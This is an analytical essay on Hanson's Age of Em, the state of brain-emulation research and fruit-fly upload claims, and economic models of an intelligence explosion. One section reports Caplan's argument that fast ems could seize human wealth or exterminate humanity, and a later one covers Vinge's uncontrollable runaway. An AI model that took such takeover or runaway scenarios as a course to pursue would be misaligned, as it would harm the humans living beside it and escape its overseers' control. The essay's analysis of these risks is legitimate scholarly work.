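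Readers should have less confidence in a conclusion that depends on more steps. If each step has an 80 per cent chance of being right, a conclusion that needs two steps has a 64 per cent chance, and one that needs five has a 33 per cent chance. The prediction of low wages depends on little more than cheap copying and competition. Predictions about the religion of ems are less certain because they depend on who gets scanned, what makes ems productive, and whether present correlations between faith and work would hold in a world without bodies.

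### What happens to humans

Humans in this world can earn wages only by serving other humans who prefer a human. But they begin as the owners of everything, including land, companies and patents. If investments keep pace with an economy that doubles every month, $10,000 becomes $41 million within a year. Hanson expects most humans to live comfortably, as retirees do now, away from the em cities. Their total wealth grows quickly but eventually becomes a small share of all wealth, because they invest less skilfully than ems and spend more of what they earn.

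People with no savings get nothing from this. In a passage that Caplan quotes in *Hanson's Predictions* on Bet On It, Hanson writes that humans without assets, charity or government support are likely to starve, and Caplan agrees. In 1994, Hanson recommended that people swap part of their future wages for shares in investment funds before ems arrive, and that governments tax ems and compensate the losers, though he doubted that politicians would identify the losers correctly. Whether most humans do well therefore depends on who owns capital at the start, a fact about present societies that can't be learned from Hanson's analysis of ems.

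The rich might not be safe either. Hanson hopes ems will leave human property alone because both groups use the same courts and banks, and seizing one group's wealth would make everyone else's less secure. In 1994 he compared this to short people, who could kill all the tall ones but don't, because they have tall friends and because another group, such as blond people, might be targeted next.

Caplan replied that the ems' speed weakens this hope. Suppose each generation of ems has only a 0.5 per cent chance of deciding to take everything. Because thousands of subjective years pass in one calendar year, he put the chance at around 40 per cent a year. That figure requires about 100 generations a year. At a thousand times human speed, a year contains 40 generations of 25 years, which lowers the chance to 18 per cent. The 0.5 per cent is only an illustration, and Caplan's point doesn't depend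 on the exact figure, because a risk that seems small to ems can be large for the humans living beside them. He added that ems would soon have an identity of their own and few human friends, while the humans held great wealth and contributed nothing.

Hanson largely accepted this. He answered that he had offered "a reasonable hope", not a guarantee, and that he could say little about what would happen after the em era, which he expected to last only a year or two. They debated the book publicly in October 2016. Caplan later reported on Econlib that Hanson saw a 30 per cent chance of ems exterminating humanity within a year, and Hanson commented that he had meant at most 30 per cent. If Caplan's argument is right, humans can't count on a comfortable retirement, but Hanson's account of wages, growth and em society is unaffected.

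### Would ems stay human?

Caplan doesn't expect a massacre, because he doesn't expect ems to have wills of their own. He thinks employers would choose to copy humble workaholics who serve without complaint. He wrote that a large majority of ems would effectively be slaves with little human personality. One reason is that most people wouldn't see software as human, and it wouldn't be human under the law. Another, from *Robin's Turing Test* on Bet On It, is that docile slaves are more profitable, since an owner spends nothing on frightening them.

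Hanson answered that most workers in history have not been slaves, even where competition was fierce, and that pain motivates people mainly in routine physical work. Caplan objected that the research on motivation covers workers who are free to quit. He pointed to Stalin's nuclear scientists, who did difficult, creative work in fear of execution and built the bomb quickly. Hanson then read up on the economics of slavery and, according to *Caplan Debate Status* on Overcoming Bias, found no reason there to expect that all ems would be slaves, let alone slaves without personalities. The economic historian Bradley Hansen (2016), in *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, thought Hanson's review was too hasty and called some of its statements simply wrong.

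Hanson's main economic argument is that slavery would bring little profit, because an owner has to pay for an em's hardware anyway and free ems work for little more than that. His own figures weaken this argument, because he puts wages at up to four times the hardware cost. The owner of the em accountant who earns $20,000 and costs $5,000 could keep as much as $15,000 a year. Some of that would go on training and time off, which slaves need too, but what remains is a good reason to own ems instead of hiring them.

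Enslaved ems wouldn't necessarily be robot-like, though, and Caplan offers little evidence that they would be. The Soviet scientists were frightened, but they still had inner lives. An employer who needs a manager or an inventor has to copy someone who can argue, persuade and notice what others have missed, and such people are seldom docile.

To find out how much this matters, Hanson challenged Caplan to test five random pages from the book's chapters on economics, organization and sociology. Caplan judged them 80 per cent wrong. Hanson counted 63 per cent from the same comments and attributed half of those errors to Caplan's assumption that ems are robot-like. If Caplan is right, most of the book's sociology is wrong, including its claims about clans, em politics, friendship and em property. Humans would own all the wealth and be in much less danger, but labour would still be cheap and human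 wages would still collapse.

Alexander thinks ems might start out human but wouldn't stay that way. Hanson suggests that tweaks could suppress ems' interest in sex. Alexander notes that ordinary antidepressants can already do this, and he expects much stronger changes to follow. An employer could give every worker the equivalent of a perfect stimulant. Ems would have no body to damage, and a saved copy could be reloaded if something went wrong. Whoever controlled an em's reward centre could make it want nothing except the task in front of it. Brain research would also speed up, because scientists could run trials on thousands of identical subjects. Alexander sees almost no interesting difference between ems like these and an economy of algorithms trading with each other for nobody's benefit.

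In *Alexander on Age of Em*, published on Overcoming Bias, Hanson replied that human traits which look like distractions are often useful. Breaks make even highly motivated people more productive, a wandering mind notices hidden problems, and love and sex help maintain working relationships. He argued that competition would be more likely to repurpose such traits than remove them. He added that Alexander, who has a full-time job and writes long essays in his spare time, is the sort of workaholic an em economy would copy.

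This argument is good for the first ems but weaker for later ones. A wandering mind is useful to an inventor, but a spur that exists for an hour to check invoices doesn't need one. In his early essay, Hanson also imagined people changing ems' values with the equivalent of drugs, or even torture, by running the same experiment repeatedly from one saved mind. He conceded that somebody would probably do it if it worked, but hoped that natural human variety would make it unnecessary. If Alexander is right, Hanson's economics still holds and growth may even be faster, but his picture of em life would be wrong, as would his claim that most ems would be glad to exist in any sense we would recognise.

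### Could governments prevent it?

Everything so far assumes that people may copy ems freely. If governments capped the number of copies, labour would be scarce again, extra capital would run into diminishing returns, and wages could stay well above the cost of hardware. A successful cap would therefore undermine more of Hanson's conclusions than any objection about em psychology would.

He thinks only "very draconian" worldwide intervention could keep wages up. His 1994 essay argues that a country that banned copying would leave the opportunity to others, and that secret copying would be hard to detect. Delay would also do harm, because computers would keep getting cheaper and the change would be more sudden when the ban failed. The first few ems could then fill nearly every job before anyone else had a chance.

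Rapid growth would give countries a strong reason to break a ban on copying. If a country with a thousandth of world output allowed copying and doubled its economy every month, it would out-produce the rest of the world after ten months. But this argument depends on the monthly doubling, which is the weakest number in the book. If Caplan's bottlenecks hold the em economy to a few extra percentage points of growth a year, a country that bans copying loses little, and restrictions could last for generations. Violations would also be hard to hide, because an em economy large enough to matter would need power stations and chip factories on a large scale. Hanson is probably right that a permanent worldwide ban is unlikely, but he says less about partial measures, such as a tax on each copy, that would keep wages higher without stopping the shift to an em economy.

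### Consciousness and identity

Hanson leaves aside whether an em feels anything. An em that behaves exactly like a good lawyer will draft contracts either way, so the answer doesn't affect wages or growth. In 1994 he observed that an em must at least act as if it feels, and that many people would therefore believe it does.

Caplan, who sees no reason why a simulation would be conscious, accused Hanson of taking a side anyway. He argued that a neutral book would be about half on biological humans, and put the actual share at 2 per cent. Hanson answered that very little happens to humans during the em era. Caplan found this bizarre, given that they all stop working and become fabulously rich almost overnight. Caplan is right that the book's emphasis makes sense only if ems matter. If they aren't conscious, trillions of them add nothing to the value of the future, and the value of the em era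 depends on how a few billion retired humans fare.

Whether ems feel anything could also affect the economy, because a public convinced that they feel nothing would be more willing to let companies own them. Caplan predicts a slave economy for this reason.

An em could be conscious and still not be the same person as its original. Hanson expects the first scans to destroy the brain, so people who think a copy would be somebody else have a strong reason not to volunteer. The em economy needs only about a thousand volunteers, however, and their copies would inherit the belief that a person survives uploading. If that belief were wrong, uploading would not offer humans the near-immortality that Hanson describes, and the first volunteers would have died, leaving behind clans of copies.

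## Whether brain emulation could still come first

Hanson assumed that other AI would be less than halfway to human ability when cheap ems arrived, because AI researchers had reported slow progress. When he asked how far their own specialities had come in the past twenty years, they typically answered 5 to 10 per cent of the way to human ability. At that pace, the whole distance would take 200 to 400 years, which leaves plenty of time to learn how to copy a brain. AI has since advanced much faster than those answers implied, so which comes first now depends on how close brain emulation is.

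### What an emulation needs

According to Hanson, ems need cheap and powerful computers, scans that show which brain cells connect to which, and models of how each kind of cell takes in signals, changes its internal state and sends signals out. In 2008, Bostrom and his Oxford colleague Anders Sandberg published a roadmap for whole brain emulation, which is still the usual starting point for judging progress. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reviews what researchers have achieved since.

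They kept the roadmap's distinction between a simulation, which matches a brain's outputs by any means, and an emulation, which matches them through the same internal causes, down to a chosen level of detail. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on a person's diary. It may imitate her style well, but if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it will probably invent one. An emulation of her brain would recall the memory or report that it had forgotten it.

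Scanning a brain produces a wiring diagram, or connectome, which records how many synapses (the junctions where signals pass) connect each neuron to each other neuron. In Mineault's *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026), the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault explains what the diagram leaves out, including the strength and delay of each synapse and the electrical properties of each cell. Modellers have to guess these values or fit them to recordings. In a 2024 model of the fruit fly's brain, Philip Shiu and colleagues gave every neuron the same properties and set

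strength of a connection = k × number of synapses

with a minus sign if the connection inhibits the receiving neuron. The constant k is a single number for the whole brain, which they found by trial and error. Each model neuron adds up its inputs, which gradually leak away, and fires when the total passes a threshold. Two connections with ten synapses each therefore count as equally strong, even if one is really much stronger.

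The model still predicted which neurons respond when a fly tastes sugar, so researchers can learn a good deal from wiring alone, at least in flies. Mammals will probably be harder. Mineault points out that fly brains closely resemble one another and that their wiring drives much of what flies do, whereas learning matters more in the mammalian cortex. An em would need to retain that learning to do skilled work such as practicing law.

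### How far researchers have got

Nobody has yet emulated any animal's brain in the full sense. The table gives approximate figures from Zanichelli and colleagues:

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped | Neurons recorded at once | Best models so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 300 | All, in about ten worms | Half | Basic behaviours in a simulated body |
| Zebrafish larva | 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, with checking unfinished | 80% of the brain | Some eye movements and responses to visual motion |
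| Fruit fly | 140,000 | All, in both sexes | Tens of thousands | Circuits for feeding and grooming |
| Mouse | 70 million | One cubic millimetre, about 0.2% | One million | Pieces of cortex |
| Human | 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, about a millionth, mostly unchecked | Tiny samples in clinics | Human-sized networks with guessed wiring |

Biologists published the worm's wiring diagram in 1986 and still can't emulate the animal, which is an embarrassment for the field. In *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), Max Schons, the physician who led the 2025 review, blames the difficulty of recording from a moving worm. Its head swings nearly twice its own width every second, and its body twists into shapes that no current algorithm can follow. The best recordings cover half the neurons of a worm held still, and less than a third when it can crawl. This is a fair defence, but it also confirms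 that forty years with a complete diagram were not enough to emulate the worm.

In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China simulated a network of 86 billion neurons, as many as in a human brain. They used 14,000 graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that also run most AI) and needed about ten hours to simulate five minutes of brain activity. They roughly estimated the wiring from an MRI scan far too coarse to show individual cells, and gave each neuron 600 synapses, a tenth to a fifth of the real number. The experiment showed that computers can handle a network of this size, but not that anyone knows the details needed to reproduce a human brain.

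### The price of a wiring diagram

Mapping the worm cost about $16,500 per neuron at 2025 prices, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, while recent projects on zebrafish larvae cost about $100 per neuron. Mouse neurons are bigger and branch more, and Schons estimates that checking a computer's tracing of one costs about $1,000 because it can take a person 40 hours. To map a whole brain for a billion dollars, the total cost per neuron would have to fall to about $10 for a mouse and one cent for a human.

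In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a medical research charity, estimated that a wiring diagram of a mouse brain would take up to 17 years and cost $200 million to $300 million for imaging, plus $7 billion to $21 billion for human checking. Three techniques have since made the task more feasible. Expansion microscopy swells brain tissue up to twenty times, so that ordinary light microscopes can show synapses. The non-profit E11 Bio marks each neuron with its own combination of proteins, which makes it easier to trace. Google's PATHFINDER software cuts human checking by a factor of about 80. At that rate, the checking in Wellcome's estimate would cost about $90 million to $260 million.

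Schons expects the first diagram of a mouse brain to cost a few hundred million dollars, or $100 million if everything goes well. At human scale, the first diagram would cost about $100 billion and later ones tens of billions, at present prices for microscopes and storage. He thinks an entire human emulation might cost tens of billions by the late 2040s, which would require those prices to fall a long way.

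### The shortage of recordings

With enough money, researchers can map a brain's wiring, because they can preserve dead tissue and slice, stain and photograph it for as long as the work takes. But they have to record the brain's activity while the animal is alive. Light penetrates only a short way into tissue, and electrodes damage what they pass through. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore consider brain models "severely data-constrained" and expect that recording every neuron in a mammal will remain extremely difficult for the foreseeable future.

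The best optical methods record a million mouse neurons about 20 times a second, or about 20 million measurements a second. Recording all 70 million neurons in a mouse brain 200 times a second, which is closer to the speed at which neurons fire, would take 14 billion measurements a second, or 700 times as many. Recording a human brain at that rate would take 17.2 trillion, or 860,000 times as many as the best methods make now.

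Researchers hope to avoid this by learning how brain structure relates to activity in small animals, then using that to predict activity in brains they can only scan. A team from Harvard, Google and the Janelia research campus has recorded 70,000 neurons in one zebrafish larva as it behaved, then scanned the same animal's brain. The method needs such pairs of recordings and scans, which are rare. Schons calls the approach speculative and surprisingly underexplored. If it fails in mammals, cheaper scanning will produce enormous brain maps that nobody knows how to turn into working emulations.

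In Schons's optimistic case, a convincing emulation of a fly or fish is three to eight years away, a mouse emulation arrives in the 2030s and a human one in the late 2040s. He allows an extra ten years for the mouse and 20 to 50 for the human, which extends the human range to the late 2090s. He based these dates on conversations with experts and on trend lines, not on a tested method, and each step depends on the one before it.

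Even then, he expects the first human emulation to be generic, because researchers will combine data from many brains. Hanson's economy needs copies of particular people who already know how to do a job. It also needs workers who can learn, which requires a model of how synapses change with experience. The review's later edition, *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), doesn't include learning in its minimum standard for an emulation, although Schons himself thinks any viable emulation must be able to learn. The rules governing how synapses change are hard to discover because scans that show synapses in enough detail destroy the tissue, so nobody can rescan the same synapse later to see how it changed. A human brain model could therefore meet the minimum standard and still be useless to an employer, since it might be unable to remember new instructions.

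### The flies of 2026

In March 2026, the chief executive of Eon Systems, a start-up that wants to emulate human brains, announced, "We've uploaded a fruit fly." The company's video shows a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to groom and eats, beside a display of flickering neurons. If the claim were true, it would suggest Schons's dates are too late.

Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a more modest system, in which the company connected Shiu's brain model to a virtual fly body that other researchers had built. Contact with virtual sugar or dust activates the matching sensory neurons, and the brain model runs for 15 milliseconds. Software then reads a handful of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands from the brain to the body and turns their activity into instructions such as "walk forward" or "turn left". The body moves, which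 changes what the fly senses, and the cycle repeats.

A controller trained to imitate real flies, not the brain model, coordinates the six legs. Eon's engineers chose some of the links between brain and body by hand, and describe the visual activity as "somewhat decorative" because it has little effect on behaviour. Learning, hormones and hunger are largely missing. The company says the demonstration doesn't prove that wiring is enough to produce everything a fly does.

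Critics say the video can't show whether the brain model is any good. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* suggests that the result would look much the same if three rules replaced the model: groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, and otherwise walk. Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* argues that even random signals could produce fly-like behaviour in such a capable body. Janelia's *Artificial intelligence brings a virtual fly to life* supports the critics, because it describes a virtual fly that walks and flies realistically under the control of an artificial network trained on fly movements. To test an emulation, researchers would have to compare its internal activity with a living fly's, including in situations that weren't used to build it.

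The 95 per cent accuracy figure that accompanied the story doesn't fill this gap. Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body* attributes it to the 2024 research, done before the model had a body, and presents it as accuracy in predicting movement. But the passage it quotes from the paper is about which neurons respond to tastes and help start feeding. Shiu, who led that research, is also a senior scientist and shareholder at Eon and co-wrote the 2025 review.

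A new wiring diagram of a male fly led to another round of videos in September 2026 that appeared to show fly brains playing *Doom* and the rhythm game *Beat Saber*. Mineault found that most of the demonstrations whose code he could trace don't connect sensation to movement through the brain. The *Beat Saber* fly's creator said it had trained too heavily on one song and barely used its eyes. The diagram is still an advance, because it includes the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, which Eon's model lacked. Future models could use it to control a body with less help from pre-trained software.

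Hanson, who advises Eon, reposted a complaint by another adviser, Kenneth Hayworth of the Brain Preservation Foundation. Hayworth had told the company not to announce an upload without very good evidence, according to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?*. So Hanson, who perhaps has the most to gain from an early em, doesn't seem to have treated this fly as one.

### Hanson's order of arrival

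The book's assumption holds only if other AI stays less than halfway to human ability until at least the late 2040s, and possibly until the 2090s. "Halfway" is hard to define. People still earn far more than machines do for mental work, so AI is far from halfway by income. It is much further along in ability, since AI systems in late 2026 write software, draft contracts and do some research under human direction (the next section examines the evidence). Income probably lags behind ability while firms learn to use new tools. AI would stay below halfway for two more decades only if its progress slowed sharply or governments held it back.

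Capable AI might also speed up emulation by tracing neurons and designing experiments. Schons doubts this would shorten the schedule much, because the work takes dozens of sequential steps, many of which depend on chemistry and living tissue. Researchers would also want to succeed with a mouse before destroying a human brain to scan it. AI good enough to remove most of these obstacles would itself have arrived before emulation.

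Hanson's later statements are less definite than the book's assumption. In a passage quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, he expects AI to cause the next jump in economic growth, perhaps as brain emulations but perhaps in "more alien forms". He still thinks human-level AI is unlikely before the pause in innovation that he predicts. That pause would begin in the middle of Schons's range of dates for the first human emulation and could delay ems too.

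Hanson has also argued that ems could matter even if other AI gets ahead. Some new technologies replace old ones almost completely, as air conditioning has replaced older ways of keeping cool in hot, rich countries. Others leave the old ones with many uses, and people still walk even though cars are everywhere. An old technology survives when the new one's advantage varies widely between uses, relative to its average advantage. Mental work varies greatly, so he expects human minds to remain better at many tasks long after computers do most tasks.

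People would still be at a disadvantage because computers improve and human brains don't. Ems would remove this disadvantage by running human minds on the same hardware as AI, and could win back jobs that humans had lost. Hanson adds that brain software is unusually well integrated, while engineers build ordinary software from separate modules that age badly. He thinks his book would still be a useful guide even if ems earned only 10 per cent of world income. In the book, he had estimated at least a 5 per cent chance that it would be useful, without assuming that ems arrive. He later raised this to 80 per cent and offered to bet at even odds.

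Variation between jobs protects ems against a moderate AI cost advantage but not a huge one, as some invented numbers illustrate. Suppose AI does the average job ten times more cheaply than an em, and that this ratio varies between jobs along a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation of a factor of ten. Ems are then cheaper in about 16 per cent of jobs, those where AI's advantage is more than one standard deviation below average. If AI is a hundred times cheaper on average, the ems' share falls to 2.3 per cent, and if it is a thousand times cheaper, to about 0.1 per cent.

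Ems would probably be at a huge cost disadvantage at first. Schons estimates that a human emulation with the simplest model neurons would need 20,000 GPUs, and would still run slowly because the chips spend most of their time moving data. If renting a GPU costs $2 an hour, the em costs $40,000 an hour, or $80 million for a working year of 2,000 hours. That is about 1,300 times a human accountant's salary of $60,000. If computer prices halve every two years, as in Hanson's growth model, the em would cost the same as the accountant after about 21 years, and would reach the $5,000 running cost used in the earlier example after about 28. Better software could shorten these times, and more detailed neurons would lengthen them. But cheaper chips would also make other AI cheaper, so they wouldn't help ems catch up with it.

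Hanson's main exception to his argument is a world in which one team suddenly discovers how to build general AI. He considers this far-fetched, and so far he has been right that no single team would get far ahead of the rest. But he contrasted it with a gradual accumulation of specialised tools, and AI has followed neither path. Several companies have built similar general systems, which learn from examples instead of relying on handwritten modules. His argument about ageing software applies much less to them. A few jobs might remain for ems, especially where customers want a particular person, but 80 per cent looks far too high unless something stops AI for decades.

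### What carries over to other AI workers

Hanson's economics depends on workers that factories can produce and owners can copy, and AI systems fit that description at least as well as ems. A developer pays once to train a model, then can run as many copies as the available chips allow. The growth formula for an em economy does not depend on how the workers got their abilities, so if AI could do every job, the same case for faster growth would apply, as would Caplan's objection about bottlenecks.

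Hanson's prediction about wages also carries over to AI, although an AI's owner might keep prices high. Competition pushes the price of AI work towards the cost of hardware and electricity, and people doing the same work must accept that price or leave. An AI worker needs no minimum income to agree to be copied, so its preferences don't keep the price up. In Hanson's scenario, though, wages fall because many capable ems compete. A company with the only model good enough for some job could charge nearly as much as a human would. Human workers would still lose their wages, but the savings would go to the company's shareholders instead of its customers.

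The use of short-lived copies also applies to AI. A company can start an AI system for one task and end it afterwards, much as Hanson's plumber uses spurs, though no surviving copy needs to remember an afternoon off.

Much of the rest of Hanson's scenario depends on ems having human minds. He predicts that they will work on hour-long tasks, based on studies of human fatigue, and that they will retire because their minds become less flexible. He expects poor ems to return to the values of farming societies, including religion, self-denial and respect for hard work, because humans held such values when they were poor. An AI system might talk about these values because it learned from human writing, but low pay gives it no reason to adopt them.

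Clans are a partial exception. Copies of one AI model share abilities and blind spots, so someone who has worked with one copy knows roughly what to expect from another. But the members of Hanson's clans also trust one another, which lets them act together. AI copies have no such loyalty unless their designers or training instill it.

Hanson's assumption that nobody can do much to redesign a mind does not hold at all for AI. Developers retrain and replace their models, often within months, so a successful AI worker need not keep the same character for long, let alone for the subjective centuries of an em's career. His hope that shared courts and banks would keep retired humans' property safe is also less well founded, because an AI system that owns nothing has no savings for those courts to protect.

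## The intelligence explosion: the argument and the evidence

For most of AI's history, people have done the work of improving it. Good's intelligence explosion would begin when AI systems took over that work. The weak point of his argument is that the work may get harder faster than the systems doing it improve. Economists have tried to measure how fast it gets harder, and in 2026 AI companies published a lot about how much their systems help with their research.

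### Good, Vinge and Chalmers

Good needed only a few sentences for the argument, which has four steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine can far surpass any person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still.
4. So there would be an intelligence explosion.

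Step 3 compares the machine's designs with human designs, but an explosion requires each machine to design something better than itself. If people designed the first machine, it meets this requirement, because anything better than the best human design is also better than the machine. The same reasoning applies to its successor, and to the one after that. But the argument doesn't establish how large each improvement will be. If the improvements shrink quickly enough, their total will stay small.

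Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, gave a version that doesn't need a machine to start it:

1. Technology will soon create minds more intelligent than any person's.
2. When such minds drive progress, progress will be much faster.
3. Progress includes creating minds that are more intelligent still, so these will arrive at shorter and shorter intervals.
4. So there will be a runaway that nobody can hope to control.

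Vinge wrote that the first such minds could be computers, large networks together with their users, people closely linked to computers, or people with biologically improved brains. He supported the second step by comparing human thought with natural selection. People can test ideas in their heads thousands of times faster than natural selection can try things out in the world. A mind that ran such tests much faster still might leave us as far behind as we left the animals. He said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, a period that has not yet ended.

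Vinge also warned against confusing speed with intelligence. A dog's mind running very fast might live through a thousand years without reaching one human insight. Hanson's fast ems would be superhuman only in what Vinge called the weak sense.

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*, made the argument more cautious and easier to attack in the right place:

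1. There will be AI at least as intelligent as an average person.
2. If there is, there will soon be AI more intelligent than the most intelligent person.
3. If there is AI of that kind, there will soon be superintelligence, which is as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse.
4. So there will be superintelligence.

Each premise holds only if there are no "defeaters", Chalmers's term for anything that stops intelligent systems from using their abilities, such as a war, a loss of interest or a deliberate ban. He allows centuries for the first premise and decades for each "soon", so he could be right even if nothing dramatic happened in any single year.

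For the first premise, he argues that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers with foresight should be able to do it faster. For the second, he argues that people will probably create AI by a method they can extend. Programmers can nearly always improve a program or a learning algorithm. Brain emulation is an exception, since a more accurate copy of a brain isn't a cleverer brain. An em economy could therefore satisfy the first premise but not the second, unless the ems helped to find another method.

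The third premise depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose superintelligence means 100 times human intelligence on some suitable scale. If every generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, the 49th is superintelligent. But if the gain starts at 10 per cent and halves with each generation, the total gain never exceeds about 21 per cent, even though every machine still designs a better one, as Good said it would.

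Chalmers thinks this is the most serious objection to the mechanism, though he expects a lack of will to be the likelier obstacle in practice. He replies that small differences in ability seem to produce large differences in results. Alan Turing wasn't vastly more intelligent than an average person, but he could design a computer, while most people could design nothing of importance. This is good evidence that a better designer achieves more with the same problem, but it doesn't show that the next problem will be as easy, and the easy problems in computing were still unsolved in Turing's time. In his 2012 reply to 26 contributions on his paper, Chalmers was mildly disappointed that nobody had concentrated on the proportionality thesis. Economists have since done so, though they rarely use the word "intelligence".

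### When feedback becomes an explosion

Let S be the efficiency of AI software. If better algorithms let a developer reach the same performance with half the computing power, S has doubled. Let R be the research effort going into software at a given time. A standard formula from the economics of innovation is

growth rate of S = c × Rᴸ × S⁻ᵇ

L measures how much extra effort helps, and is below 1 if people working at the same time get in each other's way or make the same discoveries. The other exponent, b, measures how quickly improvements get harder as the easy ones run out, and c is a constant.

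Now suppose AI systems do all the research, and the number of chips stays fixed. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so R is proportional to S. Choosing units that make them equal gives

growth rate of S = c × S^(L − b)

This is the equation for hyperbolic growth, with L − b as the exponent. Growth speeds up if L is greater than b. Dividing one by the other gives a single number, the returns to research:

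r = L / b

The parameter r is the number of times software doubles in efficiency for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Growth accelerates if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. If r is 1.2, doubling the effort makes software about 2.3 times as efficient. The same chips can then run 2.3 times as many AI researchers, which is more than the doubling in effort that produced the gain. If r is 0.7, doubling the effort lets the chips run only 1.6 times as many, which is too few to keep up the pace of progress.

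Two cases show the difference. In both, b is 1 and the first doubling of S takes six months. Each later doubling takes 2^(1 − L) times as long as the one before.

With L at 1.2, that factor is 0.87. The second doubling takes 5.2 months, the third 4.5 and the tenth only 1.7. All ten take

6 × (1 − 0.87¹⁰) / (1 − 0.87) ≈ 35 months

With L at 0.7, the factor is 1.23. The second doubling takes 7.4 months, the third 9.1 and the tenth 39. All ten take

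6 × (1.23¹⁰ − 1) / (1.23 − 1) ≈ 182 months

Software becomes 1,024 times as efficient in both cases, but this takes about three years in one and fifteen in the other. Good's argument gives no basis for predicting one over the other, because in both cases AI does all the research and its improvements feed back into further research.

Real software must also have a limit, since every algorithm needs some computation to do useful work. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, a paper for the research group Forethought, Davidson and Houlden allow for 6 to 16 orders of magnitude of further gains in efficiency, or 20 to 53 doublings. When L is 1.2, the first 20 doublings take 43 months and all the rest would take less than three months, so the limit has little effect on how long the explosion lasts but a very large effect on how efficient the software becomes. When L is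 0.7, 20 doublings take 136 years.

Nobody knows the right values for a model like this, so Davidson and Houlden run it many times, each time drawing the uncertain numbers at random from wide ranges. These numbers include r, the distance to the limit, how much AI speeds up research when it first takes over, and how much effort parallel researchers waste by duplicating work. They weight the draws so that a value is, for example, as likely to fall between 1 and 2 as between 2 and 4. This is an honest way to handle ignorance, but the results can't be better than the ranges, and the range for r matters most.

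### How large are the returns to research?

To estimate r for a field, a researcher needs a record of how much effort went in and how much the software improved. Good records are rare, and the best one that the research organisation Epoch AI found comes from Stockfish, a free chess program whose volunteers test every proposed change. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* measured effort by the number of tests, and improvement by the extra computing time that would have produced the same gain in playing strength. Its estimate of r is 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve, there is roughly a one in eight chance that the true value is above 1.

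Epoch AI also estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning (in which systems learn by trial and error), and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving software. The central estimates were all above 1, but each came from comparing a single average rate of progress with the number of people publishing papers on the subject. A widely used figure for computer vision is about 1.4. Epoch gives the chess estimate more weight because its data are much better.

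Another estimate covers the AI systems that matter most here. Tom Cunningham of METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, worked with eight other economists on Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. If software efficiency and research effort have both been growing steadily, r is simply one growth rate divided by the other. Studies of language models suggest that their software became about three times as efficient each year. Staff numbers and the supply of chips also roughly tripled each year, which gives

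r ≈ ln 3 / ln 3 = 1

This puts r exactly on the threshold, so it gives no clear answer. The inputs are also rough. Estimates of software progress range from 2.5 times a year at the largest scale, counting only the first stage of training, to 10 times a year for everything developers do. If effort still grows threefold a year, these estimates give an r between 0.8 and 2.1.

The table shows how much these differences matter if, as before, b is 1, AI does all the research and the first doubling takes six months.

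| Where the estimate comes from | r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| The American economy as a whole | 0.32 | 1.6 | 92 years |
| Chess software | 0.83 | 1.12 | 9 years |
| Language models | 1 | 1 | 5 years |
| Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.76 | 23 months |

Even a good estimate for one field may measure the wrong thing. The number of AI researchers grows when the software needs less compute to run. The computer vision figure measures savings in the compute needed for training, and the reinforcement learning figure measures reductions in the number of examples needed to learn. Progress in AI can also make each researcher more capable, which none of these measures counts. Including it would raise r, perhaps by a lot.

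Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill reviewed the same kind of evidence for vision, reinforcement learning and language models in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). Their estimates put a lot of probability on values above 1, but the ranges also extended below it, and they thought the measures of both effort and progress were very imperfect. Until someone collects better data, the intelligence explosion that I. J. Good said would "unquestionably" follow from an ultraintelligent machine seems roughly as likely as not.

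### Ideas are getting harder to find

The lowest figure in the table comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. They found that across many industries, products and firms, from farming to computer chips, each unit of research effort had achieved less over time, so steady progress had required more and more researchers. Epoch AI repeated the calculation for the whole American economy and got an even lower r of 0.25. If AI research resembled the rest of the economy, even complete automation wouldn't produce an explosion.

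The finding that ideas get harder to find shows only that b is above zero, and both worked cases assumed that b was 1. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) points out that progress can speed up even though each improvement takes more work, as long as more work gets done in a given time. Writing, printing and digital networks all helped by letting more people work at once and sparing them from repeating what others had done.

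If L is 1.2, then after ten doublings there are 1,024 times as many AI researchers, and software is improving four times as fast as at the start. Each researcher therefore contributes 1/256 as much to the growth rate, so an economist who measured research productivity during this explosion would find that it had collapsed.

So Bloom and his colleagues' general finding doesn't refute the argument, but their low value of r would if it applied to AI. The evidence from software suggests that it doesn't, since every software estimate in the table is at least two and a half times as high as the one for the whole economy. A difference is to be expected, because a programmer can try an idea in an afternoon, while a farmer has to wait for a harvest. But the difference alone doesn't show that r is high enough in software for an intelligence explosion.

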